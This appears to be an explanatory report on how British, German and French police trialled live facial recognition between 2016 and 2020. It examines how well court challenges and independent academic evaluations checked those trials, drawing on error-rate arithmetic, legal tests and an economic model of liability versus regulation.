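# Court challenges and independent reviews as checks on new AI: the record of live facial recognition

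## How live facial recognition and the two checks work

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted faces. London's main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), began scanning faces in public places in 2016 and called its early deployments trials. The technology is now an ordinary tool in London. The Met credits it with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

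The police tried live facial recognition on the general public first, and outsiders examined it afterwards. Academics evaluated some of the trials, and members of the public took forces to court. Whether these later checks can restrain the early use of a new AI capability, and where they fail, depends partly on what the software does and partly on what powers judges and academics have once the police are using it.

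### From a face to an alert

Before a deployment, the police assemble a watchlist, the set of face images to search for. South Wales Police typically put 400 to 800 people on theirs, from people wanted on warrants to people who might need protection, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020).

A camera then films the street. The software finds each face in the picture, extracts its features and converts them into a numerical template. It compares that template with those on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score for each pair. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes the same steps. The South Wales system could scan 50 faces a second.

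Somebody has to choose a threshold, the similarity score above which the system raises an alert. If a face scores below the threshold against everyone on the list, the software deletes the image. If it scores above the threshold against someone on the list, an operator compares the two images and can pass the alert to an officer on the street. That officer makes the final decision on whether to approach the person, under the national guidance in the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022).

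A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts (alerts that name the wrong person) but misses more wanted people. No threshold avoids both mistakes, because poor light or an odd angle can give a wanted person a low score, and a stranger who looks like someone on the list can get a high one. The College of Policing warns forces that focusing too much on catching everyone on the list could produce an unmanageable number of false alerts, and suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most settings. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, suggested that the Met could expect about 1 in 6,000 at the default threshold of 0.6, as reported in Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*.

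False alerts are easier to count than missed people. An officer usually discovers a false alert by looking at the images or checking someone's identity, but when the system misses someone, nobody knows that person was there. The College therefore tells forces to measure detection by "seeding", which means putting known people, such as police staff, on a separate watchlist and counting how often the system detects them.

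The same difficulty affects the design of trials. In a volunteer trial, the people being searched for have agreed to take part, so the organisers can count both hits and misses. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) notes that Berlin used volunteer watchlists. In an operational trial, the police search for real suspects among the general public, and an alert can lead to a stop or arrest. Such a trial cannot produce a detection rate unless the police also place volunteers in the crowd.

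### Two ways of stating the error rate

Suppose 50,000 people walk past a camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 70% of those 50, which gives 35 true alerts and 15 missed people. It also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 49,950 people, which gives about 50 false alerts. The police therefore receive about 85 alerts, and about 59% of them are wrong, even though the system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the people who walked past.

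Both percentages are correct. A passer-by who wants to know the chance of a false alert needs the 0.1%. An officer deciding whether to stop somebody, or anyone else judging how much suspicion an alert justifies, needs the 59%.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, which the software cannot control. The table shows variations of the example. The detection rate in its last row is an assumption, chosen only to show the direction of the effect.

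| Crowd of 50,000 | True alerts | Missed people | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong | Share of passers-by wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 wanted people, 70% detected, 1 in 1,000 false alerts | 35 | 15 | 50 | 59% | 0.1% |
| Only 10 wanted people, same settings | 7 | 3 | 50 | 88% | 0.1% |
| 50 wanted people, higher threshold: 60% detected, 1 in 5,000 false alerts | 30 | 20 | 10 | 25% | 0.02% |

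Recent British figures show how far apart the two rates can be. The Met's cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and produced 12 false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. An earlier Met report, covered in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, put the false alert rate at 0.0003% of faces scanned. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. That is also a rate of 0.0003%, but it means 100% of the alerts at the stations were wrong. For the Met, that share is probably around 1% or lower, since the force makes roughly a thousand arrests a year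 with the system.

Fussey and Murray measured accuracy per alert in their study of the London trials, and could verify only 8 of 42 alerts as correct. A police force that quotes errors per passer-by and a critic who quotes errors per alert may well be describing the same deployment.

Neither rate measures how errors are distributed across groups. In the report that the BBC covered, eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but if false alerts fell on passers-by at random, eight or more out of ten would involve black people only about 5% of the time even in a crowd that was half black, and less often in a crowd with a smaller proportion of black people. The imbalance still wouldn't prove a fault in the algorithm, because a watchlist with many black faces gives black passers-by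 more chances of a false match.

### What a court can do

In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was wise. In England and Wales, anyone with a "sufficient interest" in a decision can bring a case, normally within three months, and a claimant who relies on human rights must be a victim of the act. These requirements are easy to meet in cases about face scanning. Edward Bridges, the campaigner who sued South Wales Police, was not on a watchlist. He had been near the cameras twice, and the force did not dispute that they had recorded his face.

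If the claim succeeds, the court can quash a decision, order or forbid a particular act, or make a declaration, which is a formal statement of how the public body broke the law. Bridges obtained a declaration. The public body then has to work out what to change, and the declaration does not by itself stop it from using the cameras.

Four legal tests recur in the British cases. Two come from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life but lets the state interfere with it under certain conditions.

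One condition is that the interference must be "in accordance with the law". It must have a legal basis, and the rules must be accessible, let people foresee how the police will apply them, and protect against arbitrary use. For live facial recognition, meeting this condition depends on whether published rules determine where the police may put the cameras and whom they may put on a watchlist, or leave those decisions to individual officers.

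Proportionality is the test of whether an interference is justified by what it achieves. In the wording that Fussey and Murray quote, the measure must answer a "pressing social need", and the authorities' reasons for it must be "relevant and sufficient". The Court of Appeal weighed the actual and anticipated benefits of the cameras against the impact on Bridges. This favours whoever deploys a new technology early. The force can count benefits that it only expects, while a scan lasting a fraction of a second has little effect on any single claimant, however many other people the camera scanned that day.

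The remaining tests concern what a force did to inform itself. The equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect protected groups, including by race and sex. A force can breach this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software is biased, even if nobody has shown that it is. The Data Protection Act 2018 also requires police to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's data, before high-risk processing. Both duties apply before the cameras go up, but the force does the work itself, and a defect may surface only when somebody sues.

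### What an evaluator can do

An independent evaluator is an outside body that gets access to a trial to assess it but cannot stop it. Its independence has several separate aspects: who grants the access, who pays, who controls publication and who has to act on the result.

In London, the Met gave access to Fussey and Murray, academics at the University of Essex, and their colleagues. They sat in the control rooms, talked to officers on the street, attended briefings and some planning meetings, and read documents that the force gave them. Their funding came from outside the police, through a human rights research project with a grant from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of social science. The academics sent the Met a draft so that it could correct factual errors and reply. The Met chose not to reply, and the academics published their own conclusions, which nobody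 had a legal duty to act on.

This arrangement let the academics watch officers argue over whether two photographs showed the same person, whereas a court works mostly from documents and witness statements. But they needed permission to observe, and they saw only the last six of ten deployments. They also had little to measure the trials against, because Britain had no agreed national standards for such trials and no established mechanism for overseeing them. An evaluator can warn that a court would probably find a trial unlawful, as Fussey and Murray did, but the force is free to continue until a court agrees.

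### When it pays to wait for harm

Economists have a general account of when checks after the event are good enough. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities: letting victims sue afterwards, or setting safety rules in advance. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations:

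- whether the people running the activity or the authorities know more about its risks;
- whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it;
- whether they might escape being sued;
- what each system costs to administer.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts most of this into a small model. Someone spends an amount $x$ on precautions, an accident then happens with probability $p(x)$, and it causes harm $h$. Society does best when that person chooses the $x$ that minimises

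$$x + p(x)h.$$

Someone who fears only a lawsuit minimises something else:

$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y),$$

where $q$ is the chance of being sued after causing harm and $y$ is everything the person owns. If victims sue only half the time, the person takes precautions as if the harm were at most half its true size. A regulator can demand precautions whatever $q$ and $y$ are. However, the regulator does not know each person's $h$, and so sets one standard to suit the average risk, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

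Whether lawsuits alone or a uniform standard works better therefore depends on factors such as how much people own and how likely they are to be sued. In Shavell's example, the possible harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. Lawsuits alone work better when people own $70,000 and face a 65% chance of being sued, but the standard works better when they own $60,000 and the chance is 50%.

Judicial review fits this model only loosely. A declaration awards no damages, so a force that loses pays legal costs and suffers some embarrassment, but those costs don't depend on how many people it scanned. In the model, this resembles a very low $y$, even though a police force is in no danger of going bankrupt.

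The chance of being sued also looks low. Shavell observed that harm can be spread so widely that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile, and face scanning fits that description closely. South Wales Police may have scanned around 500,000 faces over some 50 deployments, but the challenge that reached the Court of Appeal had a single claimant, supported by the civil liberties organisation Liberty.

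The argument from knowledge is less clear. A force knows its own streets and suspects better than any regulator could, which favours leaving decisions to the force and letting people sue. But it may know very little about how its software treats different groups, and it knows least during a first trial. Similarly, in Shavell's extended model, the case for rules in advance is stronger when those running an activity underestimate a risk that the regulator understands. When the technology is new, though, the regulator may well not understand the risk either.

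Lawsuits have a cost advantage over prior approval, which is permission that a body outside the deploying organisation must give before a trial or deployment starts. Prior approval costs money every time, including for deployments that would have harmed nobody, whereas a court case costs money only when someone brings it.

In Shavell's model, a fairly modest rule set in advance, combined with the threat of a lawsuit, generally does better than either alone, because the threat pushes the more dangerous parties to do more than the rule requires. The exception is when lawsuits are so unlikely, or cost the loser so little, that the threat changes nobody's behaviour and only the rule has any effect.

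## The first police trials, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, police in London and South Wales tried live facial recognition on the general public, searching for people they wanted to find. The authorities in Berlin and Nice searched for volunteers instead. In 2025 the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared the four trials as experiments, asking what each could have taught its organisers and whether the organisers treated everyone else lawfully and ethically.

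| | London | South Wales | Berlin Südkreuz | Nice Carnival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | August 2016 to February 2019 | 2017 to 2020 | August 2017 to July 2018 | Three days in February 2019 |
| Type | 10 operational trials | 69 operational trials | Volunteer trial | Volunteer trial |
| Watchlist | 42 to 2,401 people | Typically 400 to 800 people | 312 volunteers, later 201 | Eight volunteers in one test |
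| Legal basis | Common law | Common law | Consent | Consent |
| Result that would have meant failure | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |

### London

The Met planned ten trials in different settings, from carnival crowds to a ferry terminal. Nelson (2018), in *Metropolitan Police Service Privacy Impact Assessment*, gave the purpose as evaluating the software as an open way of tracing wanted people and making public events safer. The Met also had a methodology document with narrower questions, such as how well the software would perform in the street and which conditions affected it most. Fussey and Murray quote it in their report for the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project, which also lists the trials:

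| Trial | People on watchlist | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday, November 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Port of Hull, June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
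| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

The Met changed several things at once. The first three trials used a different and apparently weaker algorithm, the watchlists grew, and the crowd at a carnival differs from the crowd on a suburban high street. The 2017 Carnival produced 96 alerts from a list of 528 people, while the first Romford trial produced 10 from a list more than four times as long. These numbers don't show how much of the difference came from the software, the list or the crowd.

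The zero for Hull leaves out 66 alerts for police staff, according to figures the Met sent to Big Brother Watch (2019). These alerts came from seeding, in which, according to Nelson, staff volunteers on a "blue" list walked past the cameras before, during and after each operation. Yeung and Li say that the London trials could not measure misses, but the Met could count misses among these volunteers. That count may not apply to suspects, because a colleague who walks past on purpose is probably easier to recognise than someone with an old custody photograph and a hood up.

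The real watchlists were loosely defined. The July 2018 assessment allowed the Met to search for people who were wanted by the police or the courts, might harm themselves or others, were connected with a local crime problem, or were missing or vulnerable. Humberside Police, the Met's partner in Hull, could count someone as "wanted by the police" without a court warrant, as long as an inspector had reviewed the case. The Remembrance Sunday list reportedly contained "fixated individuals" who were not wanted for any crime. By the final trials, the Met had narrowed its lists to people wanted for violent offences, according to its statement in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019).

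The Met did not ask passers-by for consent. Nelson reasoned that asking would defeat the purpose of collecting the data, and that anyone who later withdrew consent could make the Met delete their data. Officers gave out leaflets and put up posters, and before the Soho trials the Met said people could opt out, as reported in Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police conducting final live facial recognition trials before full evaluation*. Opting out meant taking another route, which could mean just crossing the street or walking an extra 18 minutes. The first few trials had no route around the cameras. The Met provided one only after civil society groups and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, insisted.

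The only number resembling a standard was an aim to keep false alerts below 0.1%, which, according to the assessment, a technician was to achieve by adjusting the settings on the day. The Met set no number of arrests, false alerts or missed suspects at which it would abandon the technology.

Over the ten trials, officers engaged 27 people after alerts. Ten of those alerts were correct, and officers arrested nine people. A government answer to the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*, also gives ten correct identifications but eight arrests. The same answer puts the cost of software and hardware at £240,000, which is roughly £27,000 to £30,000 per arrest, depending on the arrest count. The true cost was higher, because this figure excludes spending on preparation and staff, which the Met did not record.

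The number of faces scanned is harder to establish. Yeung and Li give a total of 18,260 for all ten trials, which is almost certainly too low. That would be about 1,400 faces a day over 13 days, four of them at Notting Hill Carnival, whereas Fussey and Murray describe cameras that normally scan many thousands an hour.

The Met's error rate also implies that the cameras scanned more than 18,260 faces in total. The earlier software produced an average of one false alert per 1,000 people over four deployments with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, according to Biometric Update's *UK police claim study support to resume live facial recognition deployments*. Only the Soho and Romford trials had lists of about that size. They produced 40 alerts, of which around 30 were false, so the cameras at those four trials alone probably scanned about 30,000 faces. For comparison, a single six-hour deployment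 in Ilford in January 2026 scanned an estimated 18,285, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The figure of 18,260 may therefore cover only some of the trials. Dividing the roughly 140 false alerts from all ten trials by it gives an error rate of about 1 in 130, which probably makes the software look much worse than it was.

### South Wales

South Wales Police ran 69 operational trials with NeoFace, the product from the Japanese company NEC that the Met also used. Many took place at large events such as football matches and concerts, and one took place at a peaceful protest against the arms trade. The force's purpose, to "test overall utility", was even vaguer than the Met's. The force also wanted to know whether the cameras helped prevent crime, but the Cardiff University academics who evaluated the trials could not quantify any effect.

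The watchlists could include everyone suspected of a crime in the area, people who might be vulnerable, and "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody. Some of the photographs came from social media, and their poor quality reportedly hurt the system's performance. The police adjusted their lists after the Cardiff academics ran an additional controlled test of image quality. So the evaluators changed the trial while it was running, though on a technical point where the police had good reason to welcome advice.

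### Berlin and Nice

At Berlin's busy Südkreuz railway station, the German Federal Police and the national rail operator, Deutsche Bahn, tested whether facial recognition could work with the existing cameras, to help the government decide whether to install it at other stations. They recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase and 201 for the second. Each volunteer received a €25 gift card, and a few of those who passed the cameras most often also received Apple watches.

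Each volunteer carried a transmitter that showed when they passed a camera. If no alert appeared, the organisers knew the system had missed someone. They could measure this for three competing products, from Dell, Elbex and L-1 Identity Solutions, and could check whether an alert was correct without stopping a passenger.

The federal data protection commissioner approved the trial on condition that the volunteers gave informed consent. Critics later objected that the organisers had not told the volunteers everything the transmitters recorded, which included speed and temperature. Blue stickers marked the test area and white ones a route around it, but the cameras could also scan ordinary passengers who missed the stickers and had not consented.

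Even here, the interior ministry did not say in advance how much "efficiency" it required. It declared the trial a success, citing 80% accuracy, whereas Yeung and Li put the success rate between 12% and 65.8%. Without a pass mark, it is hard to say whether even their lower estimate would have counted as a failure.

Nice ran a much smaller trial at its 2019 carnival, with six cameras at one entrance and software that a Monaco company, Confidentia, supplied for free. The city wanted to test how useful the tool was for its citizens' safety and well-being. Volunteers acted out scenarios such as a search for a lost child or a wanted person, and other visitors could choose whether to enter through the test area.

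The city used eight volunteers to test identity checks, in which the software compares a face with one particular photograph. One wore a disguise and another supplied a photograph that was 40 years old. Both were sensible things to try. The city called the trial a success in its report, but eight people are far too few to establish an error rate. A system that failed one person in ten would still get all eight right 43% of the time, and one that failed three in ten would do so about 6% of the time.

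### Why British police could go ahead

No Act of Parliament explicitly authorised live facial recognition, so British police relied on the common law, the law made through judges' decisions. In the 1966 case *Rice v Connolly*, the court described a police officer's power to take all steps that appear necessary to keep the peace, prevent crime or protect property. The Met similarly argued in its legal document that, while carrying out their duties, the police may do anything that is not contrary to law. On that view, the police did not need legislation to try a new technology.

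In France, by contrast, the absence of a specific law left the authorities without a clear legal basis for a large operational trial, so Nice relied on consent. British police could hardly have relied on consent on an open street, because they would have had to ask every passer-by, including the people they wanted to arrest.

The UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that the police's common law powers to gather information "do not authorise intrusive methods", so the Met's position depended on scanning faces not being intrusive. Nelson wrote that it was not, but used the definition in the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act. That definition concerns covert surveillance inside homes and private vehicles, so it does not settle whether scanning thousands of faces in a street is intrusive in the ordinary sense.

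The earliest legal document that Fussey and Murray obtained dates from 23 July 2018, when the Met had already held five of its ten trials. They could not tell whether an earlier version existed. In the South Wales case, the Court of Appeal later accepted the common law as a source of power, but rejected the broad discretion that the force's rules left to individual officers.

### Trials that lead to arrests

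Someone the police arrest during an operational trial faces the same courts and possible punishments as anyone else they arrest. For the people involved, the trial is a deployment, and calling it a trial mainly means that the police have not yet decided whether to keep the technology.

Combining research with policing also creates conflicts for the officers who run the trial. A researcher would treat someone who sees the cameras and turns around as having declined to take part, but a police officer may find the same behaviour suspicious. Officers at Stratford were briefed that avoiding the cameras was not in itself a reason for suspicion, but some treated it as one. At Romford, the police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he tried to cover his face.

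Paul Wiles, then the government's Biometrics Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee in March 2019 that the police tend to see a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". Wiles thought a trial should end with a decision, based on the evidence, about whether to go forward at all. Fussey and Murray quote his remark and a warning from the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, that it was difficult to tell whether the police were running operations or experiments.

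### The case for testing on real suspects

The police had a reasonable argument for operational trials. Tests with volunteers can show whether the software recognises a face, but not whether the police catch wanted people. That also depends on an operator judging the alert, officers finding the person in a moving crowd, and the person still being wanted. Wiles had made a similar point in 2018, writing that the gap in knowledge included the management and decision-making around the software as well as its accuracy.

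The Met held one trial with only volunteers on the watchlist, in April 2019. Members of its evaluation team told Fussey and Murray that the trial's lessons were limited because results from such an artificial setting were difficult to apply to real operations.

The volunteer trial came after all ten operational ones. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory body, had argued in July 2018 that tests in simulated conditions could have provided baseline figures for false alerts and misses. It thought the Met would have had a better case for testing on the public if the force had first exhausted the alternatives.

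The results from the 2017 Carnival support the panel's view. Of the 96 alerts, 95 were false, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. A volunteer trial in a similar crowd could probably have revealed a problem that large without sending officers after anyone. The software is now much better, and 96 of the 98 alerts at the 2025 Carnival were correct. That is a reason to repeat tests when the software changes, but it doesn't justify trying the 2017 version on the public.

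The operational trials also fell short as tests of policing. Both forces kept many officers near the cameras, ready to respond to alerts, which is not how they normally deploy officers. To find out whether the cameras helped, the Met would have needed a comparison, such as the same number of officers looking for the same people without cameras. It could not even roughly compare costs, because it had not recorded staff costs.

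### Yeung and Li's three tests

Yeung and Li accept that trials outside the laboratory can be valuable, but argue that they must be responsible epistemically, ethically and legally.

Epistemic responsibility means designing a trial so that its organisers can learn what they set out to learn. They should state in advance what that is, what they will measure and what result would count as success. Yeung and Li take the idea from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who argued that society should learn as much as possible from experiments with new technology. Yeung and Li distinguish whether the software matches faces correctly (functional performance) from whether using it achieves what the police want (operational effectiveness).

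The Berlin trial did best on this test. Its organisers asked mainly about functional performance, chose a setting like the ones where they might install the system, and could count every kind of error among the volunteers. Nice took a similar approach but had too few people, and its controlled gates resembled few other public places. London and South Wales tried to answer the harder question of operational effectiveness with no agreed measure of success, and London kept changing the conditions.

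Ethical responsibility means protecting people from harm, which normally requires participants' informed consent. The organisers in Berlin and Nice obtained consent from the people they searched for, though there is some doubt about what the Berlin volunteers knew. The British forces did not obtain it from anyone on their real watchlists. The Met did not publish information about the programme on its website until July 2018, after half the trials had taken place, and it gave local communities no say in the design.

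Requiring strict consent from everyone within range of a camera would rule out almost any trial in a crowd, including Berlin's. Yeung and Li instead want public notice, consultation and a practical way to avoid the cameras, and they rely on the law for much of the rest.

Organisers have a legal responsibility to assess people's rights before a trial starts and to build in the necessary safeguards. Nice sent its impact assessment to the French data protection authority beforehand, and Berlin had conditional approval from its commissioner. Yeung and Li consider the Met's assessment poor and think both British forces probably compiled watchlists unlawfully, although no court has ruled on that. The Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's impact assessment inadequate, but by then the force's trials had been running for years.

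Yeung and Li's comparison relied on public sources in English, which were much richer for London than for Berlin or Nice. An unpublished German test plan could have contained the pass mark that they reported missing.

They also suspect that the London trials were largely "show trials", meant to get the public used to a technology that the police had already decided to adopt. The trials had no condition for failure, which fits that suspicion. But the Met also measured how often the system missed its own staff and let outside academics into its control rooms, which suggests it had some interest in the evidence. It seems more likely that the Met wanted to learn how to make the technology work and never seriously planned for the possibility of rejecting it.

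### What the authorities did next

In January 2020 Germany's interior ministry decided to add ordinary surveillance cameras at stations and airports instead of installing facial recognition immediately. The Federal Police had concluded that the technology could be valuable, but that the authorities first needed to settle who would be responsible for it and which databases it would search. Nice's mayor, Christian Estrosi, used the carnival trial to argue for a law that would allow further use, and plans followed for operational tests lasting six months to a year. South Wales Police continued its trials while Edward Bridges challenged them in court.

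The Met had promised a full review after its trials, according to The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*. In January 2020, eleven months after the second Romford trial, it announced that it would use the technology permanently. At Oxford Circus the following month, its cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one, according to Big Brother Watch (2023). The false alert rate was 0.08% of faces scanned, within the Met's 0.1% target during the trials.

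## What the independent evaluators found, 2018 to 2020

Four groups reviewed the British trials while they were running or soon afterwards. Academics at Cardiff University evaluated South Wales Police. In London, the reviewers were an ethics panel that advises the Mayor, the University of Essex academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, and the National Physical Laboratory. Some depended on the police much more than others.

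| Reviewer | Published | Who asked for it and who paid | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiff University | September 2018 | Commissioned as a condition of a Home Office grant to South Wales Police | Police vans, system data and operators' logs, but not the criteria for watchlists |
| London Policing Ethics Panel | July 2018 and May 2019 | Standing panel set up by the Mayor of London | Information from the Met, and observation of later trials |
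| University of Essex | July 2019 | Invited by the Met, paid for by a public research council | Last six trials, briefings and internal documents |
| National Physical Laboratory and the Met | February 2020 | Commissioned by the Met | The Met was a co-author |

### Cardiff University on South Wales

South Wales Police applied for £1.95 million to buy and try the system and committed £600,000 of its own money. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) followed the project from May 2017 to March 2018. The evaluators watched operators at work, downloaded the system's record of alerts and compared it with the operators' logbooks.

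The first big deployment, at the Champions League football final in Cardiff, went badly. The system produced 2,632 alerts over four days, and operators accepted 78 of them, or 3%. The police made one arrest. At the Six Nations rugby matches in early 2018, operators accepted 46% of alerts.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Davies and colleagues counted an alert as correct if the operator thought it was, whether or not an officer then checked the person's identity. Operators also left many decisions out of their logs. In the deployments with full data, the force's first algorithm produced 2,710 alerts, of which operators accepted 94 and rejected 1,962. The other 654 have no known outcome. Excluding alerts with no known outcome raises the accepted share from 3% to nearly 5% for the first algorithm and from 26% to 35% for the second, so the improvement is large with or without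 them.

The second algorithm mostly reduced wasted effort. The police had needed almost 700 alerts for each arrest with the first algorithm, and needed about ten with the second. The number of arrests per deployment hardly changed, as the first algorithm led to four arrests over three deployments and the second to 14 over nine.

The trouble at the football final was partly due to the threshold of 0.55 recommended by the supplier, NEC, which was too low. Poor watchlist photographs added to the problem. Fifteen people on the watchlists accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, and 13 of them had pictures that were not taken in a custody suite, often showing a smile, a squint or a tilted head. The force raised the threshold and stopped using such pictures. After the academics delivered an interim report, NEC offered the new algorithm.

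The hardware also performed poorly. The force first set the software to analyse up to 300 faces a second, but had to reduce this to 50 because the system kept freezing in crowds. One researcher saw an alert arrive 90 seconds after the match, by which time the person could have been several streets away.

To measure how often the system missed people on a watchlist, the academics sent seven volunteers past the cameras in hats, glasses and headscarves. The system recognised them about 76% of the time. It missed one man on half his walks, apparently because he was blinking and trying not to laugh in his watchlist photograph. The academics did not have the money to test poor light or differences between ethnic groups. They saw no overt racial discrimination during the deployments, but warned that this might reflect who was on the watchlists.

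The evaluators also never learned how the police chose people for the watchlists. The force briefly described each list but didn't give the criteria for inclusion or say how serious an offence had to be. The evaluators recommended that the force write a policy on who could go on a watchlist, and thought that new regulation would probably be necessary.

Davies and colleagues called the question of whether the technology worked "rather simplistic". They concluded that it could help the police identify suspects, given considerable investment and effort. This is a fair description of a complicated system, but it gave South Wales Police no reason to stop. Richard Lewis of the force said the academics had provided a "balanced perspective", according to the BBC's *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'*.

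In May 2018, four months before the academics published, newspapers and broadcasters reported the force's figures for the football final, which a journalist had obtained through a freedom of information request. Those figures showed 173 correct alerts out of 2,470, which doesn't match the Cardiff count. The state of the logbooks may explain the difference.

### The London Policing Ethics Panel

The Mayor's panel, chaired by Suzanne Shale, had four members, with backgrounds including bioethics, medicine and law. It investigated the London trials for six months. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018) set out its first recommendations, which were mainly about openness. The panel found the legal basis unclear and wanted the Met to publish its view of the law before holding another trial. It also asked the Met to put information on its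 website, explain how it would decide on future use, and tell Londoners that declining a scan was not grounds for suspicion.

The Met quickly agreed to the recommendations. Commander Ivan Balhatchet said that the force had already adopted some of them and would adopt the rest by the end of July. He also acknowledged that there was "no specific legal framework" for the technology.

City Hall announced the recommendations on 20 July 2018. The Met's earliest known legal document is dated 23 July, and its next trial, at Stratford, took place on 26 July. The panel probably prompted or at least hastened that document. But the Met could meet the request by writing down its own opinion, and nobody else had to agree before it used the cameras again. The promise about suspicion was also hard to keep on the street. At least six months later, police at Romford fined a man after he tried to cover his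 face.

The panel's final advice, summarised in the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019), was more demanding. The police should use the technology only if:

- the benefits to public safety outweighed any loss of public trust;
- there was evidence that it would not create racial or gender bias in policing;
- someone assessed and authorised each deployment as necessary and proportionate;
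- operators understood the risks and their own accountability;
- the Met and the Mayor's policing office both developed strict guidelines.

It added 14 questions for the Met to consider before trying any new technology. It also advised against further trials until the Met had studied two technical evaluations and was confident of meeting the conditions. This advice was weak because the Met itself would decide whether it was confident. The Met had also finished its ten trials by then, so waiting was little burden.

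The panel surveyed more than 1,000 Londoners. About 57% found police use of facial recognition acceptable, rising to about 83% for searches for serious offenders. Support therefore depended a good deal on who was on the watchlist, which was one of the vaguest parts of the trials. Quoted in Police Professional's *New framework sets out conditions for facial recognition deployment*, Balhatchet highlighted that more than half of respondents approved, but accepted that some communities had concerns.

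### The University of Essex on London

Accounts differ on whether the Met commissioned the Essex study. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrote that the force had commissioned it. Fussey and Murray state that their funding came from an outside research council project. They later explained in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, an essay published by the AI Now Institute, that the Met had "invited" them to report. The Met therefore asked for the study and gave the researchers access, but did not pay for it.

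The academics had unusually good access to the Met. Fussey, a sociologist, watched six trials from beginning to end, while Murray, a lawyer, led the analysis of the Met's documents. Nobody at the Met refused an interview. The academics also agreed on a shared set of statistics with the Met's technical reviewers, so that any disagreement between the two teams would concern the same events. However, the academics began work only after the fourth trial, and could not examine in detail how the Met had decided to start the trials.

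#### What happened after 42 alerts

The system produced 46 alerts at the six trials, and Fussey and Murray considered 42 suitable for analysis. Officers looked at the paired photographs and rejected 16 alerts. They tried to stop people after the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped showed that the system had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

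If officers were right about all 16 alerts they rejected, the software made 30 known mistakes, and officers caught only 16 of them before stopping anybody. They acted on the other 14, even though every briefing had stressed that a computer match was not enough to establish someone's identity.

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene" and trace it largely to how the officers worked. Because a person walking past a camera is soon out of sight, control room staff sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still discussing the photographs. Every time they did, the officers tried to stop the person. Placing the officers further away gave the control room more time but made it easier to lose people.

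At the second Romford trial, officers on the street also had handheld devices that showed the alerts, which in principle added a second check. But the street officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, and they frequently overruled decisions not to. A second check would have reduced mistaken stops only if both groups had to agree to each stop. Because either group could cause a stop and neither could reliably prevent one, the extra check probably led to more stops.

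Fussey later combined the London observations with those of two of the Cardiff academics, Davies and Innes. *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* argued that police discretion shapes what the technology can do, and that the technology also shapes that discretion. This makes it hard to treat an officer's decision as a separate safeguard.

#### Old information and hurried consent

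The Met kept the information it needed for watchlists in several databases, and staff had to extract and merge the records by hand. Some entries were out of date by the time of the trial. Sometimes the system correctly recognised a person whose serious case the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for a lesser offence. Fussey and Murray thought that offence would probably not have justified a place on the watchlist.

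An arrest like this counts as a success for the software and for the police, but it complicates the legal case, because the Met justified scanning crowds by the need to find serious offenders. The academics also heard officers at Stratford justify the cameras as a way to detect suspects, deter crime, disrupt it and move it elsewhere. Each purpose would need its own assessment of whether the intrusion was necessary.

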